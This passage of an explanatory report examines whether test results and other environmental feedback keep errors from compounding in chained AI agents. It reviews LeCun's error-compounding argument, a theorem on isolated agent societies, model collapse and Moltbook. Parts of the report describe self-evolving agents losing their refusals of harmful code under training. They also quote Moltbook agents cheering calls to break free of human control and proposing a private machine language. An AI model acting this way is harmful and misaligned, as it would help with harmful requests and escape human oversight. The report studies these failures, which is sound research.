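# Open and closed loops: whether feedback from the environment stops errors accumulating in chained AI agents

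## Chained agents, feedback and the two meanings of "closed loop"

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. One task can take hundreds of calls to the model, and developers often divide the work among several agents, so that one writes a plan, another follows it and another checks the outcome. Nearly every call therefore starts from text that an earlier call produced, including any mistakes in it.

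Researchers and engineers disagree about what happens to mistakes in a chain of model calls. Some argue that the chain must get worse as it gets longer, because the chances of success at each step multiply and nothing inside the chain reliably removes errors. Others reply that agents in practical use run tests, use tools and observe the results of their actions, so they can correct their mistakes. Still others argue that models can correct their own or each other's work without outside evidence.

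The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terminology. "Closed loop" means nearly opposite things to physicists and control engineers, and people use "entropy" in at least three ways.

### Agents, contexts and harnesses

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless it is supplied again in the model's context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens (words or fragments of words) included when sampling from the model. A program called the harness fills the context and runs the actions. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools for perceiving and changing an environment; active management of the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model obeys instructions.

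*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and queries the model. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness makes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so the prompt grows with every round.

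Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop as three equations. In slightly simplified notation:

aₜ = π(hₜ)  
oₜ = E(aₜ)  
hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history so far, π is the model's rule for choosing an action aₜ, E is the environment, oₜ is the observation it returns, and f adds the new action and observation to the history. The pessimists have in mind a chain without the middle line, where the history grows only by what models write.

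### One task, run twice

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the numbers are sorted, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length.

To find the median of a list, a planner model proposes sorting the list and returning the middle element. That works for lists of odd length but fails for lists of even length. A writer model turns the plan into code, which returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 when the right answer is 2.5. A reviewer model compares the code with the plan, finds that they match, and approves the code, though nobody has run it.

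Agents in a chain can correct errors without feedback from the environment, but only by using what they learned in training or have in their context. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 116 programming problems, with one model writing programs and another reviewing them without being able to run anything. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the share of correct programs rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, as the reviewer repaired 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When the roles were swapped, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, with 3 programs repaired and 13 broken. One of the 13 was a working program for running medians, which failed after the reviewer discarded its sorted list and rewrote it around another data structure. Claude was the stronger programmer to begin with, so the experiment cannot separate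 the effect of the order of the roles from that of the gap in ability.

In a second run of the median task, the models are the same, but the harness tests the function after the writer finishes. It calls the function on 1, 2, 3, 4 and gets 3 instead of 2.5. It puts that failure into the writer's context, the writer adds a case for even lengths, and the function passes when the harness runs the test again. Running the code exposed the error, so the models didn't have to be more capable or suspect a bug.

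Multi-agent programming systems typically divide the work among a planner, a coder and a tester, according to *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025). In *ExecuGraph*, Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues (2026) added a reviewer but made its opinion purely advisory, partly because a confidently wrong reviewer had blocked correct code during early development. Code could be accepted only after a successful run, and when a run failed, the error output went back to the coder for a limited number of retries. On the team's own 30 problems, with small open models, the full pipeline showed no statistically significant improvement over a single attempt, although a different model improved from 57.5% to 80.0% on problems about graphs.

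### What "closed" means

In thermodynamics, an isolated system exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings, while a closed system exchanges energy but no matter. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses "closed loop" to suggest a sealed container, in this case a society of agents that learns only from its own output. By the paper's theorem about isolation, such a society cannot gain information about human values from within.

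Control engineers use "closed loop" to mean almost the opposite. A boiler on a timer is an open-loop system because it burns for an hour whatever the temperature of the house. Adding a thermostat closes the loop, because the controller now measures the temperature it controls. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd likewise define an open-loop controller as one that acts independently of the system's state, and a closed-loop controller as one that acts on information gathered from it.

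Writers on AI use both meanings. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), an open-loop agent carries out a plan fixed at the start, while a closed-loop agent adapts to each new observation. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) treats the bare model as open-loop and the harness as the part that closes the loop. One author can therefore write that closed loops decay and another that they prevent decay without necessarily disagreeing, because the two may mean different things by "closed loop".

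To avoid the clash, this report uses "closed chain" for a series of model calls in which each call receives only the starting material and the outputs of earlier calls, as in the first run of the median task. In a "grounded loop", the calls also receive results from outside the models, as in the second run. Those results are environmental feedback if they carry information about the effects of an action and come from something other than a language model. Execution feedback is environmental feedback that comes from running code or checking a proof.

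The word "agent" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes prompt chaining, where each call processes the previous call's output, from agents, which need "ground truth" from their environment at each step. A fixed pipeline with no observations isn't an agent under Macedo's test either. The claim that agents run in closed chains is false by definition if agents are defined this way, but not if any chain of models counts as "agents".

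### Three things called entropy

Thermodynamic entropy is a physical quantity, measured in joules per kelvin, and by the second law of thermodynamics it never decreases in an isolated system. Wang and colleagues cite that law as an inspiration, but taken literally it is of little use here. A data centre is not isolated, because it draws electricity and sheds heat, and in any case the law has no bearing on whether a program computes medians correctly.

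Shannon entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a random outcome X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, explain entropy with a coin. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because the outcome is certain. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Low entropy is not inherently better than high entropy. For example, a chain that always answers 3 to the median question has an entropy of 0 and is always wrong.

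Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left in X once Y is known. Put a fair coin under a cup and let a friend peek and report. If the reports are always right, they carry 1 bit about the coin. If the friend answers at random, they carry 0. If the friend is right nine times in ten whichever side is up, they carry about 0.53 bits, which is the original 1 bit less the 0.47 that remains in doubt.

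The same coin shows why a control engineer cares about information. Say the goal is to leave it heads up, and the only moves are to turn it over or leave it alone. Either move has an even chance of success if the controller can't see the coin, but a controller that looks first can always choose the right one. Touchette and Lloyd use a one-bit system of this kind to illustrate a general theorem that the amount of information a controller gathers limits how much feedback can improve control.

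People also use "entropy" loosely to mean things getting messy. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team that had Codex write all of its software, and discusses the clean-up under the heading of entropy and garbage collection. Codex copied the patterns it found in the existing code, including poor ones. The engineers at one point spent every Friday tidying up after it, and later automated much of that work. The problem was real, but nobody measured it in bits or in joules per kelvin, and calling it entropy doesn't make theorems about either quantity apply.

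### Chains at run time and chains in training

The median task uses a chain at run time, in which the models stay fixed while text passes between them. In a chain in training, a model generates text, the next version of the model is trained on that text and generates the next batch, and so on.

The theory of Wang and colleagues is about training. In each round, the agents sample a dataset from their combined output, and every agent then refits its parameters to that dataset alone. But Wang and colleagues draw some of their evidence from what agents wrote to one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and posting and replying does not by itself change any model's parameters. The warning in *Agentic Environment Engineering* that small early errors accumulate without correction is also about training. It concerns models trained on fixed datasets, which is different from a trained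 model working from its own earlier notes.

In a chain of calls at run time, the original request usually stays available, so a late call can go back to it. The reviewers in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, for example, had the full problem statement next to the draft. In the training chain modelled by Wang and colleagues, the next state depends only on the current one, and anything missing from one round's sample has no data directly supporting it in the next update.

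### Degrees of openness

Most systems in use fall somewhere between a closed chain and a grounded loop. A web search brings in outside text, and a page that defines the median could expose the planner's mistake. But the page cannot show what the writer's function returns, because it contains no information about the effects of the agent's actions. Another model may also have written the page.

Using a second model as a reviewer adds no measurement. A reviewer trained differently can have different blind spots, which is presumably part of what helped the GPT-5.5 drafts, but models from two companies that read each other's code without running it still form a closed chain.

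When the same model also writes the tests, only part of the feedback comes from the environment. The interpreter correctly reports what the function returns, but the model supplies the expected answer. If the model that made the faulty plan also writes a test that expects 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the faulty function passes. Deekshith and colleagues' system relies on such tests when a problem comes without tests. If the model fails to write any, the system only checks that the code runs without an error.

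Some environments are themselves models. *Agentic Environment Engineering* describes WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict how a website would respond to an action. The prediction looks like any other observation to the agent, even though no website was involved. A milder form of this occurs in coding agents when the context fills up. The harness has the model summarise its history and continues from the summary, a step known as compaction, so earlier real test results may survive only in the model's paraphrase. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later.

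A human reply comes from outside every model and can include what the person wanted, which no test contains. In Bolin's example, Codex draws an architecture diagram and the user replies that it isn't bad but is missing the bike shed. Such replies are scarce because people are slow and have other work to do.

Lopopolo's project mixes nearly all of these. Over five months Codex produced about a million lines of code, along with the tests and most of the reviews, which on its own looks like a long closed chain. But the agents also launched the application, read its logs and checked its screens. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product and ran into bugs, which the team turned into new documentation and tools for the agents. Even with that feedback, Lopopolo writes, the team does not know how well the structure of such a codebase will stay coherent over years.

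## The argument that small errors compound

The best-known case for the pessimists comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Meta when he made it. His target was a single language model writing a single answer. Such a model is autoregressive: it writes one token at a time and takes each token it has written as input for the next. LeCun set out the argument in a 2023 thread on Twitter, which a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces. Picture all possible sequences of tokens as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

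P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun wrote that training could reduce e but never remove the problem, and that solving it would require non-autoregressive models that were just as fluent. In a chain of agents, n would be the number of model calls and e the error rate per step.

Accounts of the argument's origin differ. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a LinkedIn post from May 2023.

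LeCun has since changed how he presents the argument. In his slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he gives the formula without conditions and says the problem can't be fixed without a major redesign. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), he conceded in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independent errors were a strong assumption. In his slides for a 2025 talk at New York University, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, he adds the words "assuming independence of errors" and keeps the conclusion.

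The formula does not appear in LeCun's April 2026 slides, *World Models*. There he objects that agents built on language models go straight from a situation to an action and cannot predict what the action will do. At a summit later that year, he argued instead that language models are useless for video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). Leaving out the formula doesn't mean he has retracted it, but his case no longer seems to rely much on compounding. His objection about prediction is also weaker against an agent that can try things safely. For example, a model that cannot predict what its median function will return can still run the function and check the result.

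LeCun's proposed alternative plans with a "world model" that predicts the results of actions autoregressively, with each prediction building on the last. Sawtell-Rickson points out that errors in an imperfect world model would accumulate too. LeCun's slides propose a hierarchy in which the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, which might limit this accumulation.

### From error rate to horizon

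To find how many steps H a chain can take before its chance of success falls to some level s, set (1 − e)ᴴ = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e).

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so half of all runs have failed after roughly 0.69/e steps. Rounded to the nearest step, the formula gives:

| Error rate per step | Steps until success falls to 99% | Steps until success falls to 80% | Steps until success falls to 50% |
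|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 223 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Pessimists point to the figures across a row of the table, where a chain that can complete 69 steps half the time can complete only one step with 99% reliability. Optimists compare the rows, because raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times longer, even though it looks like a small gain on a test of single steps.

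*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this horizon formula from LeCun's assumptions and uses it to defend further investment in AI. For the 50% horizon to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to about 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before, so the horizon can grow exponentially while single-step accuracy appears to be levelling off.

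The formula is also hard to refute at any one length, because nobody observes e directly and some value of e fits any success rate between 0 and 100%. If a model writes a correct 1,000-token program most of the time, its error rate can't be 1% per token, which would allow success about once in 23,000 attempts, but it could be 0.01%. Testing the formula requires measuring success rates at many lengths and checking whether they follow the predicted curve.

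### A constant error rate

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them.

Arbuzov and colleagues reject the constant rate. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. They call these key tokens and argue that the rest, which follow from grammar and nearby words, rarely go wrong. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

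P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds of token. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 90 are key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others never fail. It is correct about 40% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but the decay is still exponential if key tokens remain 9% of the text. A 10,000-token text would have 900 of them, and its chance of success would be about 0.01%. The decay stops being exponential only if key tokens become rarer as the text grows, for example because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they have not fitted their model to data.

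The error rate can also rise during a chain, so assuming a constant rate can underestimate failures as well as overestimate them. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) presents a simple model in which each earlier error raises the chance of a later one. The failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate with a clean history and c is the strength of the effect. If q is 0.1% and c is 1%, the hundredth step fails 0.27% of the time. These values are illustrative, and the paper does not estimate q or c. Sinha and colleagues measured step accuracy on a task of keeping a running sum and found that it fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes were in their context.

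### Independent errors

The argument does not require errors to be independent, though critics often attack it on that point. The probability that every step succeeds is always the product of each step's probability of succeeding given that all earlier steps did. If each of n steps has at least a probability e of failing when all earlier steps have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ, however the errors are correlated.

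Correlation between mistakes does matter when e is estimated by counting them. Suppose ten runs of 100 steps contain ten mistakes in total, a rate of 1%. About 37% of runs should have no mistakes if the mistakes are independent, compared with 90% if all ten fall in the same run. Arbuzov and colleagues expect mistakes to cluster, because a mistake on a key token commits the model to a wrong course and later tokens stay consistent with it.

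Arbuzov and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. Taking a model's most common answer over several attempts at each question raises scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. They argue that this gain would be impossible if errors compounded uniformly. But independent errors would tend to produce different wrong answers, which could leave the right one as the most common.

Majumdar (2026), *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version of the decay that doesn't assume that errors are independent or occur at a constant rate. An output is acceptable if it stays within some tolerance of a reference answer. If each new token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding that tolerance by itself, an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most e^(−εL), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Smaller deviations use up the tolerance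 and speed the decay. Majumdar expects them to do less harm in code, where tokens depend mostly on their neighbours, than in poetry, where one early slip can spoil the whole poem.

The theorem still assumes that later tokens cannot undo an earlier mistake, because Majumdar requires that the distance never shrink as the text gets longer. For code, Majumdar suggests using the number of failed tests as the distance, but that number falls whenever an agent writes a corrected function after a faulty one, as in the second run of the median task.

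### Errors that nothing repairs

A model cannot delete a token once it has written it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) infers from this that a model cannot roll back an early error. The inference fails when the model can correct the error in later text. Sawtell-Rickson gave a small Llama model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". In some runs the model then said that this was untrue and named Facebook instead, while in others it continued with the falsehood.

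Whether such a case counts against LeCun depends on what e measures. In his tree, a token leaves the set of correct answers only if no continuation could still lead to one. If a correct answer may include a mistake that is later retracted, the sentence about Apple never left that set. Errors in this strict sense are unrecoverable by definition, and the formula requires only that their rate stay above some minimum greater than zero. A rate of 1% per step sounds modest because people make ordinary mistakes about that often. But most ordinary mistakes are recoverable, so errors in the strict sense may be far rarer.

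How many errors are fatal depends on the task as well as the model. The planner's faulty median plan could still be repaired until the reviewer approved the code, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't repair the error afterwards.

A related objection is that many different continuations are acceptable. This counts against arguments that require an exact match with one reference text, but LeCun's smaller tree already contains every correct answer, and Majumdar also counts paraphrases as the same output.

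### The LessWrong exchange

*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a defence that doesn't depend on counting mistakes. A user called Razied argues that a model trained on human text is in an unfamiliar situation once its context fills with its own writing. In a chess commentary, for instance, the model might write that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has few examples of how to recover from it and continues as if the capture had happened.

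Another commenter, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern, replied that LeCun was simply wrong because "inner monologue works". The commenter argued that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the probability of error goes down as well as up. Razied accepted this for factual mistakes but separately claimed that the longer a model's text gets, the less likely it is that a human would have written it.

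The calculation runs as follows. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the model's, with entropies H(p) and H(q) in bits per token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂[q(x)/p(x)], measures how far the model's choices depart from people's. A typical human text of n tokens has probability of about 2^(−nH(p)) under p, while a typical text by the model has about 2^(−n[D(q‖p) + H(q)]). The second divided by the first is 2^(−nτ), where

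τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p).

Razied writes the ratio as e^(−nτ), using natural logarithms, and argues that τ must be positive. If so, the model's text would become exponentially less probable than human text as it grew longer.

The post's author replied that ratios like this shrink exponentially over long sequences for almost any two distributions, and that the relevant test is whether each step makes sense given the earlier ones. For example, suppose programmers choose the more common of two naming styles nine times in ten, so that each choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A model that always uses the rarer style has a τ of 2.85 bits per choice. After ten choices, its text is nearly 400 million times less probable than typical human text, but its programs run just as well. τ can also be negative: a model that always uses the more common style has a τ of −0.32 bits per choice.

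Razied's point about training is harder to dismiss. Someone who has only watched a master play has seldom seen how to rescue a bad position. Razied said that enough examples of models' mistakes and their corrections would solve the problem, but doubted that anyone would ever assemble them, because the collection would have to be many times larger than the internet. Reinforcement learning now supplies that kind of experience without anyone having to write it down, because the model practises and is scored on its own attempts.

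### Miranda's proposed test

Miranda accepts the algebra behind LeCun's formula and asks which systems it describes. He proposes measuring how often a model succeeds at different output lengths when it can use a strict verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, to back up and try again. The results would then be used to compare the formula with an alternative in which the model is either on course or off course and recovers at some rate. If the alternative fits better, LeCun's formula poorly describes models working with verifiers, though it might still describe models working without them.

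LeCun's formula is the two-state model with the recovery rate set to zero, so the two-state model can always fit the same data at least as well, and a better fit alone wouldn't be enough to favor it. A fair comparison would test how well each predicts success at lengths left out of the fitting. It would also run the same AI model with and without the verifier, to separate recovery that depends on outside feedback from recovery that happens without it.

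Miranda's follow-up two weeks later, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), reports no such measurements. It calls the formula "a motivation, not a theorem" and suggests that the leading companies have used more data and computing power to lower the error rate until the horizon exceeds what users need. The evidence for this is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to watch nearly every step a model took, and by 2026 agents routinely did long runs, but better recovery from errors could have produced the same change.

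## The argument from entropy in isolated groups of agents

LeCun's formula is about one model writing one answer, while Wang and colleagues make a more formal argument about societies of agents that keep learning from one another. They conclude that such a society cannot do all three of these at once: improve itself continually, stay isolated from human influence and remain as safe as it was at the start. They count factual accuracy as part of safety, along with ethical behaviour, so the argument would cover ordinary mistakes too.

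### The theorem

Wang and colleagues describe an agent as a probability distribution over all possible texts. They represent human values as another such distribution, π*, which gives each text the probability it would have if agents wrote as people ideally want. Nearly all of π*'s probability lies on a set of safe texts. Nobody can write π* down or sample from it, and the theorem uses it only as a reference.

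If Pₜ is the distribution of what the agents write in round t, their departure from safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(π*‖Pₜ) = Σ π*(z) log[π*(z)/Pₜ(z)].

It is zero if the agents write exactly as π* would, and large when they rarely write things that π* gives substantial probability.

In each round the agents pool their output, filter it if they like by a rule that depends only on their own current state, and refit their parameters to a sample of N texts. The society counts as isolated if

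P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, π*) = P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ),

where Θₜ stands for the parameters of all the agents. In other words, someone who already knew the agents' current state could not predict their next state any better by also knowing what people value. The society is then a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one:

π* → Θ₀ → Θ₁ → Θ₂ → …

Human values shaped the original agents through their training. Whatever later agents contain of those values has passed through every round in between. A standard result called the data processing inequality applies to any such chain:

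I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ).

For example, a friend who is right nine times in ten about the coin under the cup has 0.53 bits of information about it. If the friend tells a second person, who repeats the report correctly nine times in ten, the second person is right 82% of the time and has only 0.32 bits. Nobody later in the chain can recover the lost information without looking at the coin.

The rest of the theorem explains how agents might lose information. Let A be some group of safe texts. A sample of N texts misses all of them with probability (1 − Pₜ(A))ᴺ. With 1,000 samples, the agents will almost never miss a group that has a probability of 1%, but they will miss one with a probability of 0.1% in 37% of rounds. When they do, nothing in the new data directly supports that group. Wang and colleagues add an assumption here. If the sample contains neither A nor anything close to it, then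 the expected probability of A shrinks:

E[Pₜ₊₁(A)] ≤ (1 − η)Pₜ(A) + r,

where η is between 0 and 1 and r is a remainder that depends on the sample size. Agents might, for example, forget how to respond to questions about a rare poison while still handling common ones well. The lost probability goes either to unsafe texts or to a narrower range of safe ones, and the divergence from π* grows in both cases.

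### Why decay doesn't follow from isolation alone

According to the paper's abstract, no society of agents can be isolated, self-improving and lastingly safe. The theorem has the weaker conclusion that groups of texts that the samples keep missing face "decay pressure", and a corollary adds that isolated societies "typically" degrade.

The data processing inequality shows that information about human values cannot rise, but not that it must fall. If the friend writes the report on a slip of paper and everyone else copies the slip exactly, the hundredth person still has 0.53 bits. A society of agents could likewise preserve its original information about human values by keeping a copy of the original agents and checking itself against them. The theorem excludes this only because it assumes that each state depends only on the current parameters, not on anything stored. One remedy that Wang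 and colleagues propose is to compare the agents with the original model at intervals and partly reset them if they have drifted too far.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, used 1,429 prompts to find the internal features, less than 2% of the total, that cause a model to refuse harmful requests. They then let models train on problems they made up themselves. Within 500 steps, refusals fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. When the training also penalised changes to those features, refusals stayed above 95%, including in a longer test of up to 5,000 steps, and the models' reasoning improved about as much as without the penalty. All the safety information came in before the run started. However, refusing is only one part of safety, and the strength of penalty they chose also made a model refuse some harmless requests, though fewer than 18%.

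Mutual information is also a poor measure of good behaviour. A friend who always lies about the coin carries a full bit, and agents that did the exact opposite of what people value would carry as much information about human values as agents that respected them perfectly. An isolated society could also become safer by making better use of what it already knows. (The inequality says something only if π* is uncertain, because the mutual information with any fixed quantity is zero.)

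The argument about missed samples covers only the rounds in which the agents miss a group of texts. In other rounds the group's share can grow. In the simplest kind of refitting, the new probabilities are the frequencies in the sample, with no filter. A group with a probability of 0.1% then drops to zero in 37% of rounds and averages 0.16% in the rest, so its expected probability doesn't change. Rare kinds of text still die out one after another, because a group that reaches zero never comes back, and the divergence from π* grows on average. The theorem's conclusion is right to that extent.

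But unsafe texts disappear too. A well-aligned model seldom writes them, so they should be among the first to go, and on average their total probability stays the same. Sampling alone makes the agents more repetitive, but not more dangerous unless something else favours unsafe texts, such as a reward for completing tasks that agents earn more often by complying than by refusing. A society that answered every message with the same polite refusal would harm nobody, but Wang and colleagues would count it as a loss of safety because it would be extremely far from π*.

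That kind of collapse also lowers Shannon entropy, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues define safety as a low-entropy state and attribute its loss to rising entropy, yet one of their examples of decay is an agent repeating a single reply. Their remedies include both removing "high-entropy" samples and adding diversity to keep entropy up. Neither the inequality nor the argument about missed samples depends on entropy rising, so the inconsistency weakens the paper's explanation more than its mathematics.

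### The 20-round experiment

Wang and colleagues also ran two groups of agents, all built on the small open model Qwen3-8B, for 20 rounds. In one group, a questioner wrote questions, a solver trained on them by reinforcement learning, and the questioner trained on the solver's results. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. To test safety, the researchers made 50 harmful requests using an automated jailbreaking method and rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. They tested accuracy with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance.

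The agents were already giving fairly harmful replies under attack at the start, with a harmfulness score of 3.6. Under reinforcement learning, the score rose to 4.1, a larger share of attacks succeeded, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. The agents with memory lost their resistance to attacks more slowly but lost accuracy faster. Wang and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the summaries repeated and reinforced factual errors.

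The decline fits the theorem, but the experiment had no comparison group with outside feedback, and the researchers tested none of the remedies they proposed. The same training might have weakened the agents' safety just as much if people or tests had provided feedback.

It is also unclear how isolated the agents were. The reinforcement learning scheme follows *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026), in which the questioner and solver both use a search engine over English Wikipedia. Wikipedia contains a lot of information about what people believe and value, so agents that learn from it don't meet the isolation condition. Wang and colleagues don't mention a search engine when they describe their version, so it may not use one. The memory scheme follows *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which agents search an outside knowledge base and receive rewards for matching known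 correct answers.

The training method also differs. The theorem assumes that agents refit themselves to a sample of their own texts, whereas Yue and colleagues reward correct answers and penalise the model for moving too far from a reference version. They did not test safety, but found that the gains stopped quickly even with a search engine. Their smaller model's average score on seven sets of questions rose from 0.304 to 0.326 over three rounds, while the larger one peaked at 0.372 in the second round and fell to 0.360 in the third. The entropy of the smaller solver's answers fell sharply early on, then levelled off.

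### Safety also falls in agents that aren't isolated

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied a coding agent that worked through real software bugs for three rounds and kept notes on strategies. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% before it had any notes to 54.4% with the notes in its context, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Models trained on coding tasks they had invented themselves also became less safe.

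*SEABench* (2026) compares agents before and after they learn from experience. Learning raised the share of tasks they completed from 35.7% to 47.2%, but it also raised safety failures from 24% to 32% of 3,435 attempts. Harmless experience can also have this effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), researchers read cases in which an agent's stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved experience of simply carrying out tasks, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to carry out whatever came next.

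These results suggest a different cause from the one in the theorem. The agents learned to complete tasks, and refusing gets in the way of that. A grounded loop can correct only the kinds of error that its feedback reveals, and feedback from coding tasks shows whether a program works but not whether the agent should have written it. By Wang and colleagues' definition, an agent could run thousands of tests and still be isolated from human values, because the test results contain no information about them.

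Nine months after the theorem appeared, *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (November 2026) still described it as an open question whether safety can last without any human input.

### Moltbook

Wang and colleagues call Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, a closed ecosystem and use it to illustrate the decay they predict. In their examples, agents adopted a joke religion, Crustafarianism, and cheered an account called WinWard that urged machines to break free of human control. Others added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, or joked about a secret access key that another agent had posted. One bot replied several times to a call to overthrow humanity, complimenting its "architecture" in the same words each time. Another agent proposed a 256-symbol language for machines, and others offered improvements.

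Wang and colleagues chose these cases by hand. They did not measure how common such behaviour was or compare early posts with later ones, so the examples cannot show that anything got worse.

Moltbook was not isolated either. Its agents' owners wrote the files that set their beliefs, personalities and posting rules, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents. The site's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and journalists found a security hole that let people post as any agent.

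Li tried to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. The software behind the agents activated them at regular intervals, typically four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests a person was prompting them. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest human involvement. The account that started Crustafarianism was one of the irregular ones. WinWard was one of four accounts that together wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on a single day and often within seconds of one another.

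Timing is indirect evidence, and Li's account of the main check on the method is inconsistent. After the site shut down for 44 hours, accounts run by people came back first according to one passage, but autonomous accounts did according to another. Still, an analysis in *Mind Viruses* (2026) suggests the same conclusion. Seven synchronised bots did most of the spreading of a chain message that asked agents to repost it. A few other agents reposted it, but there was no sign that it spread further from them.

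### Model collapse and verified data

The closest parallel in ordinary AI training is model collapse, in which models lose quality and diversity when they train repeatedly on their own output. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) credits the idea to Shumailov and colleagues (2024). According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, replied that errors stay bounded if developers keep the old data instead of replacing it.

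Suppose a model estimates an average from n real measurements with variance σ². It then generates n new measurements around its estimate with the same variance, estimates the average again from those alone, and so on. Each round adds an error with variance σ²/n, so the variance of the total error after k rounds is kσ²/n, which grows without limit.

Now suppose the model keeps all its data and adds each new batch to the pile. The batch in round k is only 1/k of the data, so it adds an error of just σ²/(nk²). The total can never exceed

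(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)(σ²/n),

where π is the ordinary number 3.14. That is about 1.64 times the error from the real data alone, however many rounds follow. No new real data enters after the start, so this chain is isolated too, but its errors stay bounded. The agents in the theorem lack this protection because they refit to the latest sample alone. Keeping the data limits the damage without necessarily preventing it, and Yi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that even a small share of synthetic data can hurt a model.

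Keeping old data can't make a model better than that data allows, but an outside verifier can. Yi and colleagues analyse a model that generates data, submits each item to a verifier for a yes or no, and retrains on what passes. If θₖ is the model's estimate after k rounds and θ_c is what the verifier believes, then

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise,

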